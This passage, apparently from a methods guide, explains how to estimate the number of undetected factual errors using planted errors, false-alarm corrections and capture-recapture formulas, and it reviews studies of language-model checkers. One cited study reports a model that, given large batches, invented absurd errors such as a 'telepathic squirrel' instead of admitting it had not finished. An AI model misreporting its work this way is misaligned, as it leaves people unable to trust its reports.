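Suppose a checker finds 35 of 50 planted errors and 42 natural ones that a second person has confirmed. The estimated recall is 70%, which implies about 60 natural errors (42 / 0.70), 18 of them undetected. The 95% Wilson interval for recall is about 56% to 81%, which gives a range of 52 to 75 natural errors.

That range reflects only uncertainty about recall. Even a checker with a recall of exactly 70% would not find exactly 42 of 60 errors every time, and allowing for that variation widens the range to roughly 47 to 78. With 200 planted errors and the same recall, the range from uncertainty about recall alone would narrow to 55 to 66.

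The estimate also depends on the mix of planted errors. The same totals could come from these results:

| Type of error | Planted | Found | Recall | Natural errors found | Estimated natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong names and numbers | 30 | 27 | 90% | 18 | 20 |
| Unsupported interpretations | 20 | 8 | 40% | 24 | 60 |
| Both | 50 | 35 | 70% | 42 | 80 |

The earlier estimate of 60 is too low here because the auditor planted mostly names and numbers, which the checker finds easily, while most of the natural errors were interpretations. But 20 planted interpretations are too few to measure recall well. The checker found eight of them, which gives an interval for recall of 22% to 61%, so there could be from 39 to 110 natural errors of this type.

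Litvak suggests the same scaling by type but notes that it fails for errors no checker can find. All 11 systems in that test missed the same seven of the 100 errors, all of them omissions. When recall is zero, the formula divides by zero, so the auditor can only report that the checkers cannot measure errors of that type.

A recall of 70% would be high for some human checkers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to assess three reports of medical trials, with nine major errors planted. *Keep calm and carry on* identifies the journal as the BMJ and reports that reviewers found an average of between 2.58 and 3.0 errors, or about a third at best. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is worth publishing and may not list every mistake they see, so an auditor who asks only for errors can expect somewhat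 better results.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

The main weakness of this method is that planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared the two in computer hardware designs written as code. Twelve language models reviewed the same designs, once with a real bug from machine-written code and once with a planted one. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 planted ones. A likely reason is that each planted bug changed a single visible symbol, whereas the real bugs were part of model-generated code that looked right.

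The models found 94% of the real bugs (476 of 504) and 98% of the planted ones. This small gap in recall causes a large error in the estimate of undetected bugs. Dividing 476 by the recall for planted bugs gives a total of 485, which is close to 504 but implies that only nine bugs remain undetected instead of 28.

Planted errors can also be too hard, if the person writing them tries to outwit the checkers. The auditor largely controls the difficulty. The models Verma tested caught 93% to 100% of the errors when a cited case was replaced with an unrelated one, but 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions when the case was right and only the page number was changed. If a test used only one of these kinds of error, the same model could look excellent or poor depending on which kind it was.

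An inexpensive way to compare planted and natural errors is to shuffle them together and ask experienced editors which ones somebody planted. If the editors do much better than guessing, the planted errors are not realistic. A related check is to ask how convincing the planted errors are. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), GPT-4 wrote false statements into its own answers. Of the false statements that annotators marked, they rated 41% likely to fool a reader, 47% unlikely to, and 13% neutral. The researchers call more than half of them convincing, but only by including the neutral ones.

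A stronger test measures recall on natural errors that somebody else found. The auditor can take errors that a source survey uncovered, restore the articles to their uncorrected form, and give them to a checker who has not seen them. If the checker finds 70% of the planted errors but only 18 of 40 natural ones (45%), the 42 errors in the earlier example imply a total of about 93, not 60. Even 93 may be too low, because errors that one person has noticed are probably easier to find than those that nobody has.

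People can also label ordinary machine-written text from scratch, though this is expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators check each of 1,913 claims from model answers to Japanese questions, at about $7.50 per claim. The annotators found 250 false claims, so each naturally occurring error cost about $57 to find. All six models the researchers tested judged claims that directly answered the question less accurately than side details. A test that plants errors only in side details could therefore overstate how well a checker catches errors in the main point.

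Using a program to label the natural errors saves money but can ruin the comparison. In *AtomCite* (2026), which tested checkers of page citations in long documents, the automatic labels for natural errors differed from people's judgements in 65% of one sample and 37% of another, compared with only 7% of a sample with planted errors. With the faulty labels, a checker that raised many false alarms appeared better than a more accurate one.

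### Allowing for false alarms

In the methods described so far, a second person confirms every reported error. That is impractical when a language model checks 100,000 claims, and the raw error rate it reports can be badly wrong. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two automatic verifiers on the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI answers. One marked 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%.

The auditor can correct such a figure using the checker's sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and its specificity, the share of correct claims that it passes. A checker flags some of the wrong claims and, by mistake, some of the right ones:

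observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out this derivation, which is the same Rogan-Gladen adjustment that an earlier section applied to AI-text detectors. Planted errors provide the sensitivity, and claims that people have confirmed as correct provide the specificity.

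When few claims are wrong, false alarms make up most of the observed rate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 claims are wrong, and a checker has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong claims but also 297 of the 9,900 right ones, for an observed rate of 3.77%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.01.

The corrected rate is very sensitive to small mistakes about specificity. It becomes 1.6% if the auditor assumes a specificity of 97.5%, 0.4% at 96.5%, and negative at 96%. Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming 70% or 90% changes the corrected rate only to 1.1% or 0.9%. Measuring a specificity of 97% to within half a point takes about 4,500 correct claims, so an auditor of fairly clean text should spend most of the effort confirming correct claims rather than planting more errors.

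Published corrections often rest on few labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and measured its specificity as 91 out of 94, or 96.8% (Wilson interval 91% to 99%). The paper set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, which avoids negative results but does not show that the true rate is zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity estimate based on three labelled examples made three of four corrected rates negative.

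The correction also fails when a checker flags almost nothing or almost everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged no problems in a batch where people confirmed 23, and no formula can recover the number of errors from a count of zero. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), the open models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one reported them in nearly all. If a checker flags good and bad articles about equally often, sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

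### Using precision instead of specificity

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues use the earlier formula based on precision and recall to estimate how much of a model's output is hallucinated:

hallucination rate = detections × precision / (recall × total tokens).

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model produces. In the last example, the checker's precision is 80 in 377, or 21.2%, so 377 × 0.212 / 0.80 again gives 100 wrong claims.

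The two corrections agree only if the auditor measures precision on text with the same error rate as the text being audited. If the auditor instead used a test set in which 20% of claims are wrong, precision would be 87% at the same sensitivity and specificity. The correction that uses precision would then give 410 wrong claims instead of 100.

The multilingual study may have this problem because it measured precision on test answers that GPT-4 had deliberately filled with false statements, then applied that figure to ordinary answers from 11 other models in 30 languages. The resulting rates averaged between 7% and 12% of tokens, and could be too high if the ordinary answers contained fewer errors than the test answers.

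The researchers compared two ways of scoring their detector. For German, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5 against GPT-4's record of what it had inserted but 65.0 against human annotations. The hallucination rates based on these two sets of labels were still strongly correlated, at 0.83, but both calculations started from the same detections, so some of that agreement was inevitable. Both sets of labels also covered the same altered answers, so the comparison cannot show whether the detector's precision holds for ordinary answers.

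In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they reviewed, a precision of 83.2%. The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors, which is its recall. Correcting for precision and recall gives 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. The uncertainty in recall alone gives a range of 5.6 to 7.8.

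The interval doesn't reflect all the uncertainty in this figure. The confirmed mistakes came from 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious problem. It flagged such problems in only about 27% of all the papers, and its precision may be lower in the rest. The planted errors were in five papers, all co-written by members of the research team.

### Combining many machine verdicts with a few human ones

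Prediction-powered inference avoids having to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to calculate valid confidence intervals from a small set of human labels and a large set of machine predictions, however the machine makes them. For an error rate, the steps are:

1. Run the automatic checker on every claim.
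2. Draw a random sample of claims and have people check them without seeing the machine's verdicts.
3. In that sample, subtract the machine's error rate from the human one.
4. Add this difference to the machine's error rate for the remaining claims.

Suppose an automated checker reviews 10,000 claims, and people check a random 500 of them. In this sample, people and the checker both mark 14 claims as wrong, people alone mark four, and the checker alone marks 16. People therefore mark 3.6% of the sample as wrong and the checker marks 6.0%, a difference of −2.4 points. If the checker flags 5.5% of the other 9,500 claims, the estimated error rate is 5.5% minus 2.4 points, or 3.1%.

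Its margin of error is about 1.8 points. Ignoring the machine and using only the 500 human verdicts would have given 3.6%, with a margin of 1.6 points. The checker has made the estimate less precise because it disagreed with people too often. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness and fixes it with a weight, λ, that determines how much the machine's verdicts count:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (machine rate elsewhere − machine rate in the sample).

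When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the machine's verdicts, and when λ is 1, it matches the original method's. The best value depends on how closely the two sets of verdicts agree. Here the best value is about 0.44, so the estimate is 3.6% + 0.44 × (5.5% − 6.0%), or 3.4%, with a margin of 1.3 points. Getting that margin from human verdicts alone would take about 740 claims instead of 500.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased. But this assumes the human verdicts are correct. If the human checkers find only 70% of errors and raise no false alarms, the estimate will on average be 70% of the true rate. The auditor still has to measure the checkers' recall by planting errors, then divide the estimate by that recall.

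The human sample must also come from the text under audit. The Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse a sensitivity and specificity measured on another text, which takes less work but assumes that the checker performs equally well on both.

### How many errors language models find

Recall varies so much across tests of language models that an auditor cannot safely borrow a figure from someone else's test. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the lowest figures. In autumn 2024, the researchers added deliberate errors to a table of data and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare it with the ten documents it came from. The model found two of the 39 errors overall. It caught one of ten wrong publication dates and described the other nine as correct. It also cited page numbers as the origin of some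 of the wrong entries.

The researchers gave the model five documents at a time, with one set of instructions for many tasks, which may have hurt its performance. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of this kind. Their model recovered 50% of planted errors in single documents and 60% in small batches, but only 2.8% in large ones. It reported absurdities that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel", instead of indicating that it had not finished.

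Alharbi used two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large-Instruct-2411, to review manuscripts submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. They caught 12.1% of the 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Without the instruction to cross-check, neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy falls when the tables show it rising. Pixtral-Large had also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews caught them, which could have skewed the results, although human checking confirmed 92% of a sample of 63 judgements.

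Newer models do much better. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors in Litvak's test for about 30 cents per paper, while a commercial tool called Reviewer3 caught 30. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields. GPT-5.5 found 60% of them when it read each paper in one pass, and 72% when a program led it through the paper passage by passage.

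Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and gave each model either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions.

| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
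| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

Even with the long instructions, these models found only 11% to 21% of the wrong citations in astrophysics. An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 found 27%; it could download the cited papers but never did. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, found 47%, and it has to open every cited paper it can retrieve. Opening the cited papers made no clear difference for machine-learning papers, probably because the models' training already covered that literature better.

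There is less evidence about natural errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over half of the known errors that human authors had made in equations and proofs. In *GANDR* (2026), a checker of legal citations found 87.5% of the claims that two law-trained annotators considered faulty. The annotators judged only claims the tool had extracted, so the figure leaves out any errors in sentences the tool skipped.

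A model with lower recall can be better for estimating an error rate if it raises fewer false alarms. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong page references but also flagged 35% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4% of the valid ones. If 5% of citations have a wrong page, and the auditor knows both models' sensitivity and specificity, the auditor needs about a seventh as many citations with Claude Opus 4.6 as with GPT-4o to estimate that rate with the same margin of error.

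## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between checkers

When two people check the same text separately, the overlap between their lists suggests how many errors both missed. If the lists are nearly identical, few other errors probably remain. If they hardly overlap, each checker missed most of what the other found, and there are probably many more that both missed. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total number of errors. Biologists developed it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch are marked.

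### Pólya's formula

The mathematician George Pólya applied this idea to proofreading in 1976. Suppose a text has e errors, and two checkers find any given error with probabilities p and q. One will find about a = pe errors and the other about b = qe. If they work independently, both will find about c = pqe of the same errors. Multiplying a by b and dividing by c cancels the unknown probabilities:

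ab / c ≈ (pe × qe) / (pqe) = e.

The checkers have found a + b − c different errors between them. Subtracting these from the total leaves the number that both missed, which Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives as

(a − c)(b − c) / c.

Suppose checker A finds 60 errors, checker B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. A found 30 of B's 50 errors, or 60%. If A also found 60% of all errors, the total is 60 / 0.60 = 100, which is the same as 60 × 50 / 30. The two lists contain 80 different errors, so both checkers missed about 20. This method uses B's list in place of a set of planted errors, which someone would have to write.

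If the lists have no errors in common, the formula divides by zero, and with only a few shared errors it is unreliable. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count:

total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1.

Its estimated variance is

(a + 1)(b + 1)(a − c)(b − c) / ((c + 1)² (c + 2)).

In the example, the estimated total is about 99 errors, with a standard error of about 8. The 95% interval runs from 84 to 115, so the checkers may have missed between four and 35 errors. If the counts were a tenth as large, with one checker finding six errors, the other five, and three of these found by both, the estimate would be 9.5 and the interval about 6 to 13. The lower limit should then be eight, because the checkers would already have found eight different errors.

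*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies these formulas to two automatic searches of 2,000 prediction markets. A keyword search flagged 49 markets and a search by meaning flagged 56, with 30 markets flagged by both. The estimated total is 91, with a standard error of 6.8. The paper warns that this is probably too low, because two programs are likely to flag the same cases.

Pólya's argument is informal. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2026) proves that if the checkers are independent and each is equally likely to find any given error, the probability that ab/c is close to the true total approaches 100% as the number of errors grows. For checkers who find 60% and 50% of errors, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 20% of the true total in 95% of cases only once there are about 25,600 errors. For a text with 100 errors, it guarantees nothing. The standard error of 8 shows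 that the formula is much more accurate than the theorem guarantees when its assumptions hold, so the larger risk is that they do not.

### When the checkers are not independent

*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes the problem with a table of who found what. In its example, x is the unknown number of errors that both checkers missed.

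| | B finds it | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds it | 30 | 30 |
| A misses it | 20 | x |

The odds ratio for this table is 30x / (30 × 20). If the checkers are independent, it is 1, which gives x = 20. In general, x, the number of errors both checkers missed, is 20 times the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 3 means that A's odds of finding an error are three times as high when B has found it as when B has missed it. In that case, x is 60 and the total number of errors is 140 instead of 100. The odds ratio cannot be calculated from the two lists alone, because it depends on x.

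Checkers become positively dependent if they discuss the text, follow the same checklist, or see each other's marks. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If A concentrates on figures and B on quotations, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate of missed errors will be too high.

Both checkers must also read the same version. If an editor corrects everything on A's list before B starts, B cannot find any of those errors, so the overlap is zero however good the checkers are.

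### Errors that are hard for everyone

Two checkers who work without consulting each other can still produce dependent lists, because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose a text has 50 easy errors, which each checker has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each checker finds 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, and their lists share 40.5 easy errors (50 × 0.9 × 0.9) but only 0.5 hard ones (50 × 0.1 × 0.1).

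The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 errors in total. The checkers found 59, so the estimate is that they missed about two, when they actually missed 41. The large overlap among the easy errors makes both checkers look thorough, and the hard errors have little effect on the estimate because they rarely appear on either list.

The size of this bias depends on whether the same errors are hard for both checkers. If p̄ and q̄ are their average chances of finding an error, the formula gives roughly

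true total × p̄q̄ / (p̄q̄ + covariance),

where the covariance between the two checkers' chances is positive if they find the same errors easy. In the example it is 0.16, so the estimate is 0.25 / 0.41, or 61% of the true total. If the errors that were easy for one checker were hard for the other, the covariance would be −0.16 and the estimate would be 278. If the two kinds of difficulty were unrelated, the estimate would be about right, even though each checker found some errors much harder than others.

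An auditor can reduce the bias by making a separate estimate for each type of error, such as wrong numbers or unsupported interpretations. This works if the errors within a type are about equally hard to find, but estimating the hard types takes a lot of text. In a sample where the two checkers' lists would share half a hard error on average, Chapman's formula would give 35 hard errors if the lists shared none and 17 if they shared one.

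Errors that neither checker can find do not affect the estimate. If the text with 100 errors contained another 25 that neither could find, A would still find 60, B would still find 50, and the estimate would still be 100. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, the omissions that every system overlooked were errors of this kind.

### Matching the lists and removing false alarms

The auditor also has to decide which entries on the two lists describe the same error. One checker may write "wrong year" where the other writes "the closure came before the inspection". If the auditor fails to recognise six of the 30 shared errors, the overlap falls to 24 and the estimated total rises from 100 to 125. If the auditor wrongly matches six pairs of different errors, the estimated total falls to 83. The estimated number of missed errors changes by a larger proportion, rising from 20 to 39 in the first case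 and falling to nine in the second. The auditor can prevent most of these mistakes by giving both checkers the same numbered list of claims and asking them to state what is wrong with each claim they flag.

Sometimes matching is impossible, for instance because a checker recorded only the number of errors in each article. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show that the counts alone can be enough. If r₁ and r₂ are the average numbers of defects that two inspectors find per item, the true average is about

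r₁ × r₂ / covariance of the two counts.

Estimating missed errors without matched lists takes far more data. In one simulation, items had an average of ten defects, and the inspectors found 40% and 70% of them. With 100 items, the standard deviation of the estimate was 2.5, or 1.3 with a more complicated method. Matched lists would have reduced it to about 0.4. Estimating without them also assumes that defects are scattered at random among the items, but errors in articles cluster. If the variance in the number of errors per article is twice the average, the formula gives half the true rate.

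False alarms usually push the estimate up, because two checkers seldom raise the same ones. Suppose ten of A's 60 errors and ten of B's 50 are false, and none of the false ones are on both lists. Then A found 50 real errors, B found 40, and both found 30 of the same ones, so the estimated total should be 67 instead of 100. If two checkers each had the 83.2% precision of the one Bianchi and colleagues used, and never raised the same false alarm, the estimate would be 1.44 times what it should be (1 / 0.832²). Before the lists are compared, someone who doesn't know which checker reported each error should therefore check that it is real.

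### More than two checkers

A third checker can reveal dependence between the first two that their lists alone don't show. Suppose A and B have an odds ratio of 3, so the text has 140 errors, 60 of which they both missed. Checker C works independently and finds half of the errors in each group, whether both A and B, only one of them, or neither found them.

| Found by | Errors |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 15 |
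| A and B only | 15 |
| A and C only | 15 |
| B and C only | 10 |
| A only | 15 |
| B only | 10 |
| C only | 30 |
| Nobody | 30 (unknown to the auditor) |

The three lists contain 110 different errors. Pólya's formula, applied to A and B, estimated only 100 errors in total, so something must be wrong with it. (Real counts would vary by chance and would not fit this neatly.)

Chao's lower bound uses the number of errors that exactly one checker found, f₁, and the number that exactly two found, f₂. With t checkers, the number that nobody found is at least about

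((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2f₂).

If many errors were each found by only one checker, there are probably many others that no checker found. Here f₁ is 55 and f₂ is 40, so the bound is 2/3 × 55² / 80, or about 25 missed errors, and the total is at least 135. This is a lower bound because the method allows some errors to be harder to find than others but does not show how many are so hard that almost nobody finds them. It assumes that the checkers are about equally good and work independently. Even then, random variation in the counts can push the bound above the true number.

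A log-linear model can include dependence between particular checkers. It expresses the logarithm of each expected count in the table as a sum of terms:

log(count) = base + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC.

The term A applies to errors that A found, AB to errors that both A and B found, and so on. The auditor fits the model to the seven known counts and uses it to predict the eighth. Leaving out all three pair terms assumes that the checkers are independent. Including AB allows A and B to depend on each other but keeps C independent of both. This gives the same estimate as treating A and B as one checker and applying Pólya's formula to their combined list and C's. A and B together found 80 errors, C found 70, and 40 are on both lists, so the estimated total is 80 × 70 / 40 = 140.

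| Method | Estimated missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear model, no pair terms | 20 | 130 |
| Chao's lower bound | at least 25 | at least 135 |
| Log-linear model, AB term only | 30 | 140 |
| Log-linear model, all pair terms | 30 | 140 |

Adding terms makes the estimate less precise. The standard error is about 10 with the AB term alone and about 22 with all three pair terms. The model with all three also has seven terms for seven counts, so it fits any table perfectly and the auditor cannot test it. It still assumes that the dependence between A and B is the same for errors C found and errors C missed. With three checkers, the auditor therefore has to choose a model based partly on knowledge of how the checkers worked.

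### Tests against known totals

Software engineers have tested these methods more thoroughly than editors have, because they use inspections to decide whether a document is ready for the next stage. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) used experiments in which NASA professionals looked for defects in software requirements. One document described a cash machine and had 29 known defects, and another described a parking garage and had 27. These were natural errors, made while the documents were being written. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from each document's inspectors, estimated the total number of defects from each team's lists, and compared that estimate with the known total.

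The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to be useful. Even the best compromise for three inspectors had a median error above 27%. With four or more, methods that accounted for some defects being harder to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Chao's estimates came closest to the true total on average but occasionally far exceeded it.

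For four or five inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, which extrapolates from how much the combined list of errors shrinks when one inspector is left out. Its simplest form takes the number of errors on the combined list and adds (t − 1)/t times the number that only one inspector found, where t is the number of inspectors. For the three checkers above, it adds 2/3 × 55, or about 37, for an estimated total of 147.

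The real underestimates may have been somewhat worse, because the known total for the study's NASA documents consisted of defects that people discovered later in development. Any defect that nobody ever noticed was missing from both the total and the lists.

Briand and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to editing, in which Wohlin and others had inspectors read a text with spelling and grammar mistakes. Capture-recapture again gave totals that were too low. The estimates improved when the researchers calculated separate totals for the mistakes that many inspectors had found and those that few had found.

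El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors checking documents with 30 defects. They found Chapman's formula the best of six methods for deciding whether to inspect a document again. When each inspector had a 72% chance of finding any defect, the formula's median error was zero. When 20 of the 30 defects were so hard that each inspector had only an 8% chance of finding them, its median estimate was about 14 defects, which is 53% too low. The covariance formula above gives nearly the same result. When the inspectors hardly ever found the same defect, Pólya's formula usually gave no estimate, and Chapman's gave about three defects instead of 30.

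A poor estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a publisher rechecks any text in which the checkers found less than 57% of the errors, the average for software inspections in a review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite. If a text has 30 errors and the checkers found 20, the publisher should accept it, and would do so even with an estimate of 24 errors. But if they found only 14, the same estimate would put the share found at 58%, and the publisher would accept a text that needed another check. Because the estimates tend to be low, this mistake is more likely than rechecking a text unnecessarily.

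The detection profile method avoids an explicit model of dependence. The auditor sorts the errors by how many checkers found each one, fits a falling curve to these numbers, and extends it to estimate how many more errors exist. This estimate can be much too high. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) describe an inspection in which the team found 13 of 15 defects, each found by at least two people. The fitted curve fell so slowly that it implied 28 defects. The researchers suggest using a straight line in such cases, and they give a rule for choosing between the detection profile method and capture-recapture. On the NASA data, the rule was about as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme results. A similar test with news articles would be useful.

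### Whether language models make the same mistakes

Language models can easily produce several lists of errors, but the models' own mistakes are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

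Models from the same company made more similar errors, but using models from different companies did not guarantee independent errors. One model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and size. Better models may therefore find more errors but be less useful as independent checkers.

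More recent tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and used a file-compression program to measure how differently the models wrote. The average agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Choosing models that write very differently therefore seems to reduce shared errors, but even these pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

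Models that choose the same wrong answer in a quiz may not overlook the same errors in an article. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a task closer to a document audit. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

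The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of judges with the same kind of correction that applies to claims from one article:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

Changing the instructions or the randomness of the models' answers had almost no effect on how similar their errors were, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Ten human annotators were equivalent to about four to six independent ones. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable readings. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

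A correlation of this size would make Pólya's formula badly underestimate the number of missed errors. Suppose two models each find 60 of 100 errors. If they were independent, they would share 36. With a correlation of 0.39, they share about 45, and the formula gives a total of 80. The auditor would conclude that both models had missed five errors when they had missed 25. This is a rough illustration, since Kohli's figure combines missed errors with false alarms.

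Data from Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, allow a direct test of the formula. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 85 of these errors between them, including 35 that both found. The two lists of errors found therefore had 120 entries in total. For a given total, ab/c is largest when the lists are equally long, so the formula can estimate at most 60 × 60 / 35, or about 103 errors. That implies at most 18 undetected errors, but the two reviews missed 65.

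Because the total is known, these figures also show how dependent the reviews were. The odds ratio was at least 35 × 65 / (25 × 25), or 3.6. An auditor can measure this ratio with planted errors and then multiply the estimated number of missed natural errors by it, if planted and natural errors are about equally hard to find.

Running one model twice gives a worse estimate. In Song's study, two reviews by the model that wrote the text found 64 errors between them, and repeated reviews by the same model shared an average of 52% of their combined findings. At that overlap, the formula gives at most about 71 errors instead of 150. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models again, they found no new errors. If every error on the second list is also on the first, c equals b, so ab/c equals a. For the best model in that test, the formula would have estimated 71 errors in total and none missed, although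 29 remained.

A model is particularly poor at checking text it wrote itself. In *Verification Mirage*, a 2026 study of questions about medical images, six models judged wrong answers without being told which model had given them. Each was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had given that answer itself, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high.

Using several models can still help find errors. Together, the systems in Litvak's test found 93 of the planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, although a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, found that models with similar false-alarm rates tended to make the same mistakes, so adding another of the same type contributed little. A publisher can combine the models' lists of suspected errors and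 correct everything that a person confirms, but should not use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many errors remain.

### Checkers who use different evidence

Two models that read the same article and documents will both accept a claim from an outdated source, and neither can check a quotation from an unrecorded conversation. Giving one of them different instructions does not supply the missing evidence.

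A better pair is a document audit and a survey of the people named in the text. An auditor may overlook a wrong date on page 40 of a report, while the person concerned remembers the date. That person may have forgotten an exact figure that the report states clearly. Errors that are hard for one method to catch are therefore less likely to be hard for the other, as the formula requires.

The two lists cover different claims, however, so the auditor should first mark which claims each checker could judge. Suppose an audit of articles whose sources replied finds these confirmed errors:

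| | Document audit | Source survey | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that both can judge | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| Claims that only documents can settle | 30 | – | – |
| Claims that only sources can judge | – | 16 | – |

Applying the formula to all the errors found gives 54 × 36 / 12, or 162 errors. This is probably too high, because 46 of the errors found could not have appeared on both lists. For the claims that both checkers could judge, the estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12, or 40 errors, of which the two checks missed eight. Chapman's formula gives a total of 39, with a standard error of 4.6.

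The overlap can also be used to estimate each check's recall. The document audit found 12 of the 20 errors that sources reported, or 60%, and the sources reported 12 of the 24 that the audit found, or 50%. If the same rates apply to the other claims, the 30 errors found in claims that only documents can settle imply a total of about 30 / 0.60 = 50, and the 16 found in claims that only sources can judge imply about 16 / 0.50 = 32. Adding the estimated 40 errors in claims that both could judge gives 122 instead of 162. This total still leaves out errors in claims that neither could judge, such as an account of a private meeting that the source did not attend.

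Sources' complaints need confirmation, which can bring back the dependence between the two checks. Suppose only sources reported eight of the errors in the shared claims, and documents confirm four of these but cannot settle the other four. If the auditor discards the unsettled four, the survey's list shrinks to 16 errors and the estimated total falls from 40 to 32, because the auditor has kept only errors that a document audit could have found. It is better to calculate the total both with and without the unsettled complaints, and to look for other evidence, such as a second person who was present.

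Some errors will escape both checks because both rely on the same source. If a company's press release gives a false sales figure, an article that repeats it will match the release, and the company's spokesperson is unlikely to object. An independent record, such as the company's audited accounts, might reveal the error.

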